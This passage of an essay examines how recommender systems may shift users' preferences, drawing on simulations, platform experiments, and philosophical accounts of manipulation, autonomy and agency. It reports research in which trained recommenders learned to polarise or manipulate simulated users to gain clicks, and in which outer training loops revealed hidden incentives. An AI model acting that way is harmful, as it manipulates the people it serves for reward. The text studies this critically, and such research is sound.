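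A system with a short horizon can still change its users. If the one-day system shows the angry clip once, by accident or to collect data, the chance of a click on it rises to 0.9 and the system will show it from then on. A longer horizon can even protect users. Suppose a clickbait video has a 0.7 chance of a click today but disappoints the user so much that the highest chance of a click on any video tomorrow falls to 0.4. The one-day system shows it, but the two-day system shows gardening because the clickbait would bring only 1.1 expected clicks over the two days. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

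According to the Forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but current ones probably don't. Changing people is hard, so any gain might be too small to distinguish from noise, and showing people what they already like is an easier way to get clicks. A feed full of angry posts wouldn't prove that a system chooses posts for how they change users. If the angry clip had started with a 0.7 chance of a click, both systems would have shown it regardless of its effect on the user.

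### Simulated users

Keeping a system focused on immediate rewards is harder than it looks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when a learning program behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They tested whether incentives stay hidden with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program trained to maximize only its current score should never cooperate, and simple programs of this kind almost never did.

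The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and made small random changes to their training settings. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each one was still training only on its current score. Those that had happened to cooperate in earlier rounds were scoring well when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

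Krueger and colleagues found something similar on a toy news site, where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and users came back more often if they liked the top story. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately and its users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the site, so they showed only that the outer loop increased it. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

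Companies run a similar outer loop by hand when they test versions of a ranking for months and keep the one that brings the most people back. Even if each version optimises only for the next step, this selection can favour a version that changes its users' preferences.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. The program recommended 30 posts to each simulated user, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers drew on studies of polarization to build in an effect whereby posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own.

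With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. It spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, because nothing it showed them changed their tastes.

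Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder program that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record. It earned about as much reward as the polarising strategy and was less harmful. They find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy anyway. But the result also suggests that a company might give up that strategy without losing much reward.

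In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a new feed would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They trained a neural network on 7,500 short records of what simulated users saw and chose, and kept another 2,500 to test it. The network estimated the preferences behind each choice, then predicted how those preferences would change under a feed that was not in its training data. Its estimates came close to those of a method that was given an exact model of how the simulated users changed.

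The researchers then scored the posts users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender. Training rewarded the penalised feed for high scores on all three.

| Simulated feed | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
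|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed scored best on the preferences it had helped to create and worst on the other two. The penalty reversed this, but it also cut the score for current preferences by almost 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would consider a drop of that size small.

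The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which the long-horizon feed's incentive would lead it to change users' preferences. Users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so the feed did better by moving people towards those preferences. The random feed also changed users' preferences, though in a different direction, so it is not neutral either.

Results also depend on how the simulated people respond. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who react to recommendations instead of absorbing everything they see. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct long-run effect on these people's opinions.

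### Systems that already look ahead

Several large platforms have trained their rankings on more than a user's immediate reaction to a post. Pinterest has the best-documented recent system. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Its ranking models credit a post with what the user does after opening it, such as saving or downloading other posts later in the session, and give less credit for later actions. Pinterest now uses this method in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications.

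To decide which actions to reward, the Pinterest team studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth were the best predictors of this increase. So Pinterest chose its rewards partly because they predicted more frequent visits, which may not reflect a change in taste. Someone may visit more often simply because they find good recipes there.

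Other platforms report smaller experiments:

- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group. Training the ranking to predict whether people would return to posts they had saved raised such return clicks by 0.95% to 1.42%.
- Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trained its short-video feed on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.
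- YouTube has used reinforcement learning in part of its recommender. Live tests changed watch time by less than 1%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).
- *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on a video platform with 40 million users. Planning for the whole session instead of the next video increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%.

The main weights X published in August 2026 reward reactions to the post being ranked, not visits on later days. But a formula that appears to look only one step ahead can still account for long-term effects. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a one-step system makes the same choices as a far-sighted one if each option's score includes the right bonus for its future value. In the two-day example, adding tomorrow's 0.9 to the angry clip's score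 and tomorrow's 0.6 to the gardening clip's is enough to make a one-day system choose the angry clip.

These tests show that companies pursue long-run engagement and can increase it a little. The tests measured visits, views and saves, so the gains could come entirely from better guesses about existing tastes rather than from changing what people want. The experiment in which X's algorithm shifted political opinions did measure a change in people, but not whether that change helped the algorithm increase engagement.

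The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. A recommender can therefore make a temporary change in behaviour last, but the experiment doesn't show that a recommender would itself steer people towards such a change.

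Researchers outside the platforms rarely have the data to trace how recommenders and users influence each other. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, point out that most datasets record what users chose but not what the recommender had shown them. Researchers would need records, over many rounds, of the recommendations, users' reactions and each retraining of the system. To detect a change in preferences, they would also have to measure preferences separately from clicks.

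### Which preferences should judge the change?

Suppose a man who finds opera tedious hears a series of well-chosen arias on a music app, and a year later he loves opera. Another man finds a conspiracy theory about vaccines absurd, but his feed shows him a series of videos promoting it, and a year later he believes it. A good standard for judging changes in preference should explain why most people would welcome the first change and regret the second.

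Both changes were bad by the men's earlier preferences, since neither man wanted what he got. Judging by earlier preferences also protects whatever preferences a person starts with. If Bob had begun as a believer, a system that served his first preferences would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he began to doubt. Serving earlier preferences can even make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

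Both changes were good if we judge them by the preferences each man ended up with, since the opera lover is glad of his new taste and the believer is glad that he, as he thinks, woke up. A system scored by people's later preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences. Kanwal and Tran's proposal runs into this problem because it requires people to endorse a change when looking back from their final state, though this is only one of several conditions.

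Requiring the earlier and later preferences to agree doesn't help. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which a system may act only if the user would rate the result at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they might come to have. This rules out the opera as well as the conspiracy videos, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many cases the rule would only allow the system to do nothing.

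No way of combining earlier and later preferences can distinguish Bob's case from the opera case, because the values can be the same in both. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to Bob and each later one +100, and an opera listener could value the first aria at −100 and each later one at +100. Whatever makes one change better than the other must therefore be something besides these preferences.

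One possible explanation is that people have wishes about their own preferences. The first man may have wished that he enjoyed opera, perhaps because his wife loves it, while few people wish to become conspiracy theorists. This explains the difference when such wishes exist, but many people have no view about tastes they have never considered. These wishes can also change along with the preferences. The believer may now be proud to be someone who questions everything, so we would still have to choose between his earlier and later wishes.

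Kanwal and Tran also ask whether a person's wants, goals and values fit together. That test can give the wrong answer in both cases, since a new love of opera may conflict with a man's budget and his idea of himself, while a conspiracy theory can fit with everything else a believer thinks.

The remaining standard is how the change happened. The opera lover learned what to listen for, could have stopped at any time, and judged opera only after hearing it. The believer saw the same false claims repeatedly and few rebuttals. As Krueger and colleagues note, seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, so repetition could have persuaded him without any better evidence.

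| Standard | Taste for opera | Belief in the conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Bad | Bad |
| Later preferences | Good | Good |
| What he earlier wanted to want | Good, if he wished he liked opera | Bad, if he wished to avoid such beliefs |
| How the change happened | Good, if he learned by listening freely | Bad, if repetition and one-sided evidence persuaded him |

The process standard gives the most convincing answers, but part of its advantage comes from the examples. A conspiracy theory is a claim about the world, so it can be false in a way that a taste for opera cannot. The standard itself considers only how someone came to a taste or belief. It would favour the conspiracy theory if one person came to like opera only because an app played it until it became familiar, while another correctly concluded, after careful reading, that officials conspired to hide a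 crime.

Using it also requires a view about which ways of changing people are acceptable. Whether an unacceptable way amounts to manipulation is a further question. A platform can tell from its records how often a user saw a claim and whether he ever saw a rebuttal, but not whether he changed his mind because of a good argument or because he had seen the claim forty times.

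## When influence through a feed is manipulation

A feed can change what people notice, believe or want without manipulating them. Philosophers usually define manipulation by contrasting it with other kinds of influence, especially rational persuasion, nudging and coercion.

Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Suppose a photo of a bombed street is circulating on X. A note beneath it persuades rationally if it links to the original photo and shows that it comes from an earlier war.

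The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a way of arranging people's options that predictably changes what they choose, without removing any option or making it much more expensive or difficult to choose. For example, an app nudges its users towards the chronological feed if it opens on that feed and leaves the algorithmic one a tap away.

Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. If a baker got nearly all her orders through Instagram, the platform could coerce her by threatening to hide her posts unless she bought advertising. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) also counts making users watch one video to reach another as mild coercion, although most people could close the app.

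Manipulation influences people without reasoning openly with them or forcing them. Brown cites a leaked Facebook strategy document about using young people's activity to work out when they felt "stressed", "useless" or like a "failure". A feed that showed a teenager advertisements for diet pills at such moments would manipulate her by almost any definition. Facebook denied targeting people in this way.

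Some nudges may also be manipulative. One defence of nudges is that some arrangement is unavoidable, since every feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) replies that this doesn't justify every arrangement. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door and make him late for his interview.

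### Three definitions of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. It must also be hidden deliberately, and if the user sees through it, it is only attempted manipulation.

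But some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. Klenk adds the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes Twitter's algorithm favours emotive posts and knows the radicals she follows want to stir her up. She still comes away resenting the left more.

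Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that people who see an influence and give in to it have simply acted for a bad reason, like a dieter who takes a slice of cake when a colleague waves it at her. This explanation fits the dieter better than it fits Marianne, because Marianne never decided to feel resentful.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. A car salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride would stop being manipulation as soon as the buyer noticed it, and policymakers might try to educate users when they should be regulating platforms. But the account doesn't require policymakers to choose education over regulation, because a law can also punish failed attempts at manipulation, as laws against fraud often do.

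In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account, to manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of certain standards for her state of mind. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, stresses that this account centres on the person exerting the influence, who must do so intentionally. The standards are also the ones that person accepts, so a preacher who frightens people with a hell he believes in is not manipulating them. Other philosophers don't rely on the influencer's standards and ask whether the resulting belief or emotion really is faulty.

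Nagging and peer pressure are hard to fit into the 1996 account, because their targets may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2025 Noggle therefore proposed a broader "Mistake Account", on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's own better judgement. A father makes the second kind of mistake if he has decided against buying his son a phone but gives in after the twentieth request.

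Klenk's definition has two parts. One person manipulates another by:

- aiming to make them do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregarding whether that method reveals to them any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may still care about the target. A mother who gets a toddler to bed with a story about a monster knows that sleep is good for him, but the story doesn't show him why. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) restates the definition so that it no longer requires a human aim. On this version, an influence is manipulative if it has the function of affecting people and its form is not explained by the purpose of showing them reasons.

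This covers much of selling and parenting. Klenk accepts that and denies that manipulation is always wrong. But the word then loses much of its critical force, since calling someone manipulative is normally a complaint.

### Applying the definitions to three feeds

In the first case, a ranking model learns that angry posts get replies and moves them up the feed. Nobody at the company planned this, and users don't know about it. In the second, a platform's owner secretly orders engineers to rank one candidate's posts higher before an election. In the third, a woman reads how an engagement-ranked feed works, tries both it and the chronological feed, and chooses the engagement-ranked one because it is livelier.

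| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Falling short of standards (Noggle, 1996) | Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed that favours anger | No, because nobody meant to hide it | No, because nobody is trying to make users' emotions unsuitable | Yes |
| Owner's secret boost | Yes, if it influences voters' decisions | Yes, if the owner wants voters to give the candidate more attention than he thinks is warranted | Yes, unless he chose the posts to show voters reasons |
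| Knowingly chosen feed | No, as far as she understands it | No, unless someone is trying to mislead her | Yes |

Audits have found that engagement ranking can amplify anger. A feed that does this can become manipulative even if its ranking stays the same. If executives read such an audit, kept the ranking and told users that it simply showed them what mattered most, they would be deliberately hiding its influence. The feed would then be manipulative under the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence.

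Under the Mistake Account, the same feed could manipulate a reader with one post and not with the next. For example, anger is a fitting response to a true report that a landlord stole tenants' deposits, but not to a made-up quotation.

Klenk judges both posts the same way, because the system chose each for its predicted replies. On this view, even a feed full of sound arguments would be manipulative if the system picked them only because they kept people reading. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who uses rational arguments only because they win votes. The feed's readers would be manipulated even though they got good reasons, because they would get them only by luck. The system would drop the arguments as soon as insults kept people reading longer.

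The owner's secret boost is the best case for the hidden-influence account. Suppose the owner sincerely believes that the press has ignored an excellent candidate. By his own standards, he is helping voters attend to what matters, so on Noggle's 1996 account the boost isn't manipulation. It could be manipulation by an objective standard, but that would require first settling how much attention each candidate deserves. On Klenk's account, the owner avoids manipulation if he boosts the candidate's speeches because they give voters reasons. Yet voters who found out would object to the secrecy, even if every speech was well argued.

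The woman who chose her feed knows the general rule but not why a particular post appears. If she had to know every weight to be properly aware, almost every ranked feed would be covert, but if a rough idea were enough, almost none would be for an informed adult. Knowing the rule also doesn't stop a post from angering her, as Marianne's case shows, or keep her from scrolling longer than she thinks she should. When she does that, she acts against her own judgement, which on the Mistake Account is the kind of mistake manipulation can exploit.

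Under Klenk's definition, her feed is manipulative because her choice doesn't change how the system picks posts. But her choice may make the manipulation acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drama, which can play on an audience's emotions without wronging anyone. People buy tickets to horror films to be frightened. The comparison works for the woman as long as the feed is what she thought she was choosing and she can easily leave. It gives little reason to accept the manipulation of a user who has never changed the default.

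### Whether manipulation needs an intention

People can probably manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but it is plausible that she is doing that. Another philosopher, Marcia Baron, says manipulation requires only that the manipulator aims to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and is reckless about how. By that standard, a company could manipulate users if it wanted replies and took no care over how its ranking got them.

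It is harder to say whether a recommender system can manipulate people when nobody has been reckless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that systems trained to increase clicks or watch time may learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by the philosophers behind the paper "Manipulative Machines", describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to find videos people will like. The algorithm learns to show American users far-right calls for insurrection alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer does not foresee this, yet the horrified viewers, at least, seem to have been manipulated into watching.

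Simply removing intention from the definition would make it too broad. The post gives the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months since leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced his desires without appealing to his reason, but has not manipulated him.

The philosophers argue that an influence is manipulation only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and is present partly because it does. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would have rationally chosen to. But the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face.

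This test suits recommender systems, because training selects posts for their effects on behaviour. But it is hard to apply, because viewing time alone can't show whether a video interested people or held them against their better judgement. Evidence that users would have preferred to stop, such as their use of time limits, would support a charge of manipulation better than a long average session would.

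Other philosophers still hold that manipulation requires intention, so they call what such systems do "manipulation-like". The label matters little in practice, as long as nobody uses it to excuse the company. The Cardiff post calls the algorithm itself the manipulator but still says companies should take precautions before releasing such an algorithm.

### Endorsed desires and where they came from

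A common view is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that a manipulated person still makes her own choice. But someone who wants lower rents and votes based on a false claim about housing policy is less able to achieve the goal she chose, which is plausibly also a loss of autonomy.

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish autonomy from the right to have it respected. If the owner's secret boost changed nobody's mind, voters would have decided as autonomously as before, but he would still have violated their right to be treated as people who can make informed decisions.

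Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy depends on a person's attitude to her desires or on something outside that attitude. On Harry Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. On this view, a feed doesn't threaten its users' autonomy if they endorse what it leads them to do. Suppose a man's feed shows him bodybuilders every day for a year, until he wants to train for four hours a day and is proud of wanting to. He counts as autonomous because he endorses the desire, even if the feed also produced his pride.

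On rival accounts, his autonomy depends on how he came to have the desire and whether he can still respond to reasons, for example by cutting back if his doctor told him that he was ruining his knees. These accounts handle his case better, but they need a criterion for which histories undermine autonomy, and every desire has causes that nobody chose. A brother who trained every day might have given him the same ambition. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that it is difficult to draw this line without being arbitrary.

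They are sympathetic to combining the two approaches, so that an autonomous person both endorses her motives and can step back from them and change her mind. They add that psychologists have found that even trivial features of a situation influence people's choices. Freedom from all outside influence can't be the standard for autonomy, because nobody would meet it.

### Brown's argument about authenticity

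Etienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, applies the idea of endorsed desires to feeds. The argument concerns authenticity, or being true to oneself, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse, which Brown calls volitional alignment, and when they understand themselves.
2. Social media recommenders rely mainly on behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, which doesn't reveal which desires people endorse.
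3. So recommenders lead people to act on desires they do not endorse.
4. Recommendations can also prompt people to ask who they are, which helps them understand themselves.
5. Therefore, filtering affects people's capacity to be their authentic selves, both for worse and for better.

Brown illustrates volitional alignment with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She turns up at work every day, so her behaviour suggests she wants to practise law. A user's behaviour on a feed can be misleading in the same way, since someone who stops at a video may have enjoyed it or hated it.

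The third step needs more support, because a system that can't tell which desires people endorse could still satisfy those desires by accident. Brown also has to show that engagement often conflicts with endorsed desires. For compulsive use, this is supported by evidence that people pay to limit their own use. For politics, it is supported by evidence that Twitter users rated the political tweets its algorithm chose below the chronological ones. These findings give much less reason to expect a conflict in a feed of recipes.

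Brown illustrates the fourth step with Hao, a fictional bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His feed fills with posts for LGBTQ+ people. He concludes that he behaves like a member of that community and decides to explore a part of himself that had become less prominent. The BBC journalist Ellie House similarly reported realising she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist.

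The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind from an algorithm's predictions. Those predictions rest on what similar people did, whereas it is up to each person what to believe, want and intend. Doyle's example is an Amazon wristband that estimated its wearer's mood from tone of voice. It would be odd for a wearer to insist that he was angry and give the wristband's reading as his evidence.

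Brown replies that Hao and House used the algorithm's recommendations to raise a question and then answered it for themselves, whereas Doyle's argument applies only to people who accept the prediction at face value. Brown adds that it can be reasonable to learn from people like oneself, for instance when deciding whether to have a child. Philosophers dispute that example, but the first reply doesn't depend on it.

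A more damaging objection is that users don't know why the system shows them particular posts. It might be responding to Hao's address, if he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. This matters little for Hao, because he already knew he was bisexual. It matters more for Brown's other invented character, Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed shows her posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives to correct this, but she may be getting the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

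Brown's remedy is a feed that explains its recommendations. The explanation "People like you enjoyed this" would not have helped Farah, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. Explanations that specific are hard to produce, because the categories a model finds may not match any that people use. Some systems generate explanations after making a recommendation, and these give little insight into how the algorithm works.

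### Widening choice

Supporters of recommender systems can argue that filtering often makes people more autonomous. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, so removing irrelevant options can help them choose in line with their interests and think carefully about the rest. A system can also suggest things users would never have looked for. A teenager who follows only pianists will see mostly piano music in a chronological feed, while a ranked feed might show her a woman building a harpsichord. If she takes up instrument-making, the feed has influenced her by giving her an option she could examine and reject.

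This benefit can conflict with giving users more control. Brown favours feeds that let people say what they want, including "middleware", independent ranking services that users could plug into their accounts. But if House had been able to choose exactly what to watch and listen to, she might never have received the recommendations that made her think.

Brown suggests controls that show users the system's guesses about them. For example, a platform could tell users that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether they would like more. Users could then correct mistakes without losing the chance of discovery. But such a message could expose a teenager who shares a phone with her parents, so a platform would need to let users decide whether to see these guesses.

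House's story and reports from other users who felt "seen" by an algorithm show that feeds can help people understand themselves, but not how often this happens or how often people make Farah's mistake.

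## What it takes to act through a recommender system

People who ask whose agency a feed exercises may be asking who causes the result, who controls it, whose purpose it serves, or who must answer for it. The answers can differ even in simple cases. A boy who leaves a gate open causes a farmer's sheep to escape, but he doesn't control where they go. A bus driver controls the bus, but the route serves the company's purposes. A minister may have to answer to parliament for an official's mistake that she neither caused nor knew about.

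Knowing what causes a feed's effects does little to show whose agency it exercises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which things act on each other whenever one changes another, so that agency is almost everywhere. The sociologist Bruno Latour built a theory on this sense. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* explains that he counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, even a hammer or a basket. By that standard, a feed's actors include the woman who pauses over a video, the strangers who paused before her, the engineers, and the battery in her phone, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whom to complain to.

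### Acting for a reason

The standard view in philosophy, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is much narrower. It holds that action is behaviour guided by the agent's reasons, and a reason usually combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. For example, a woman acts for a reason when she flips a switch because she wants to read and believes it will turn on the light.

Suppose a woman turns on a light and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, alerting the burglar is something she did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". For Davidson, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man who bumps into someone. He has acted if he was jumping clear of a car, but not if a dizzy spell made him do it.

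Many philosophers add that the goal and the belief must cause the behaviour in the right way. Suppose an engineer wants to promote a friend's post, and the idea makes her so nervous that she mistypes a number, which promotes the post. Her wish caused the result, but she did not promote the post intentionally.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya argues that guiding something can be enough to count as acting, even if the agent didn't start it. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill because he is happy with its speed and can brake if he needs to. Nobody starts each ranking in a feed by hand, but if guidance is enough, a person could still act through the feed by watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong.

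### Tools, representatives and groups

A person acts through a tool when the tool carries out her intention, even if she does not control every step. For example, a passenger who gives a driverless taxi a station's address uses the taxi to get there, although its software picks the lanes and turns.

Acting through a representative works differently. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) describes cases in which one person's or group's action counts as another's. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. The representative needs authority to act for the other party. A spokesperson can announce a product recall on a company's behalf, but a visitor who reads out the same words in the lobby cannot.

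*Proxy Responsibility* (2026) gives the example of a landlord (the principal) who sells a property through an estate agent (the proxy). A principal may use a proxy because he lacks the time, expertise or resources to act for himself. On this account, the proxy must perform the action intentionally, so a hammer can't be a proxy, and neither can a recommender system unless it can act intentionally. Someone who calls her feed her "news editor" may still be using it as a tool, but she has not appointed a proxy in this sense.

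People also act as members of groups. A violinist plays only her own part, but she and the rest of the orchestra perform the symphony together because they all intend to. Sixty strangers practising in separate rooms would not be performing a symphony, even if they happened to produce the same sounds.

### Three questions to ask of each party

These ways of acting suggest three questions about anyone who might be acting through a feed:

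- Control: would the feed differ in the intended way if this party willed otherwise?
- Purpose: is the system's objective this party's purpose?
- Authorisation: did this party authorise the result, so that others can fairly ask it to justify that result?

A party acts through the system in the full sense if the answer to all three questions is yes. Mixed answers are common, and saying which answers are yes is then more informative than arguing over the word "agency". There is no separate question about causation because almost everyone involved would meet that condition.

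Influence counts as control only when it works "in the intended way." The nurse influenced her feed without controlling it, because her furious reply brought her more of the posts she disliked. Users can also feel in control when they are not. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022) cites research in which even placebo controls could make users more satisfied.

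The control question can mislead when people decide something together. Suppose a company's board votes nine to two for a new ranking. If any one of the nine had voted against it, it would still have passed eight to three, so none of them controlled the outcome alone. But the board as a whole did, so the question has to be asked about the group as well as its members.

A feed can benefit a user even if its objective is not hers, just as rain benefits an umbrella seller without falling for that purpose. Users often can't tell whether a feed's objective is their own because, as König points out, they commonly can't see the goals a recommender system optimises.

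Letting users set the goals themselves would only partly solve this. A user would have to decide what a good feed means to her and then translate it into settings, such as how much a post's age should matter relative to its popularity. König worries that doing this teaches people to see themselves in terms a computer can process. Many people's purposes are also too vague to translate this way. If someone opens an app "to see what's going on", several quite different objectives would fit that purpose.

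Authorisation can be general. A landlord who hires an estate agent authorises the ordinary steps of a sale, including many he will never hear about, but he doesn't authorise the agent to lie about damp in the cellar. A party that didn't authorise a harm can still be responsible for carelessness. If a woman leaves her gate open and her dog bites the postman, she may owe him compensation for failing to shut the gate, although she never authorised the bite.

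### A letter, an estate agent, a thermostat and a crowd

| Party | Control | Purpose | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who dictates a letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant who types it | Partly | No | No |
| Seller who hires an estate agent | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for an honest sale |
| Buyer whom the agent shows around | Partly | No | No |
| Owner who sets a thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
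| The thermostat | No | No | No |
| One person in a crowd that blocks a road | No | No | No |

The letter is the manager's because she chose what it would say, wanted it sent for her own purposes and signed it. Her assistant had some control over it, since he could have typed something else. But if the letter dismisses an employee, the employee should ask the manager for the reasons. So being able to change a result is not enough to make it one's own.

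The estate agent is the closest of these cases to a feed. A buyer says she wants three bedrooms and a garden, and the agent shows her houses that have them. When she changes her mind, he changes the list. But he works for the seller, so he shows her an overpriced house first and mentions the cheaper one only when she is about to leave. Although her wishes affect what she sees, he is trying to satisfy the seller, so the seller is acting through him and she is only using his service.

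If the buyer had hired her own agent, and that agent had secretly taken money from the seller, she would have authorised the search but not the favouritism. The stated purpose of the search would be hers. It would then be misleading to say either that she chose the houses or that she had no part in choosing them.

A thermostat turns the heating on and off all day without anyone's help, but it does so to keep the temperature its owner chose. The control question hardly applies to the thermostat, because it has no will that could have been different. For the owner, the answer is "yes" only if the dial is connected to the heating. In a hotel room where the dial is disconnected, a guest may turn it up, feel warmer and be satisfied, although the manager's setting controls the heat.

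Nobody acts through the crowd as a whole. Several hundred people walk over to look at a burst water main, and an ambulance can't get past. Each person walked there intentionally, but none meant to block the road, and it would still have been blocked if any one of them had stayed at home. They could have kept it clear by acting together, but they had no shared plan and no way of making one. An outcome can therefore result entirely from intentional actions without being something anyone did intentionally. If the same number of people stood in the same places to protest, blocking the road would be something they did together. The crowd's relation to the blockage would also change if a police officer asked everyone to move and they stayed.

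### Agency in degrees

The thermostat gets three "no" answers, but it still does more than a stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts a fire, ants building a nest and a person making a phone call. All three are active, but the ants act in a sense that the fire does not, and the person acts with a kind of intention that many philosophers reserve for humans.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, offer a more detailed way to describe such differences. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

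1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals or values and using its resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out and carrying through a sequence of actions over time.
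6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

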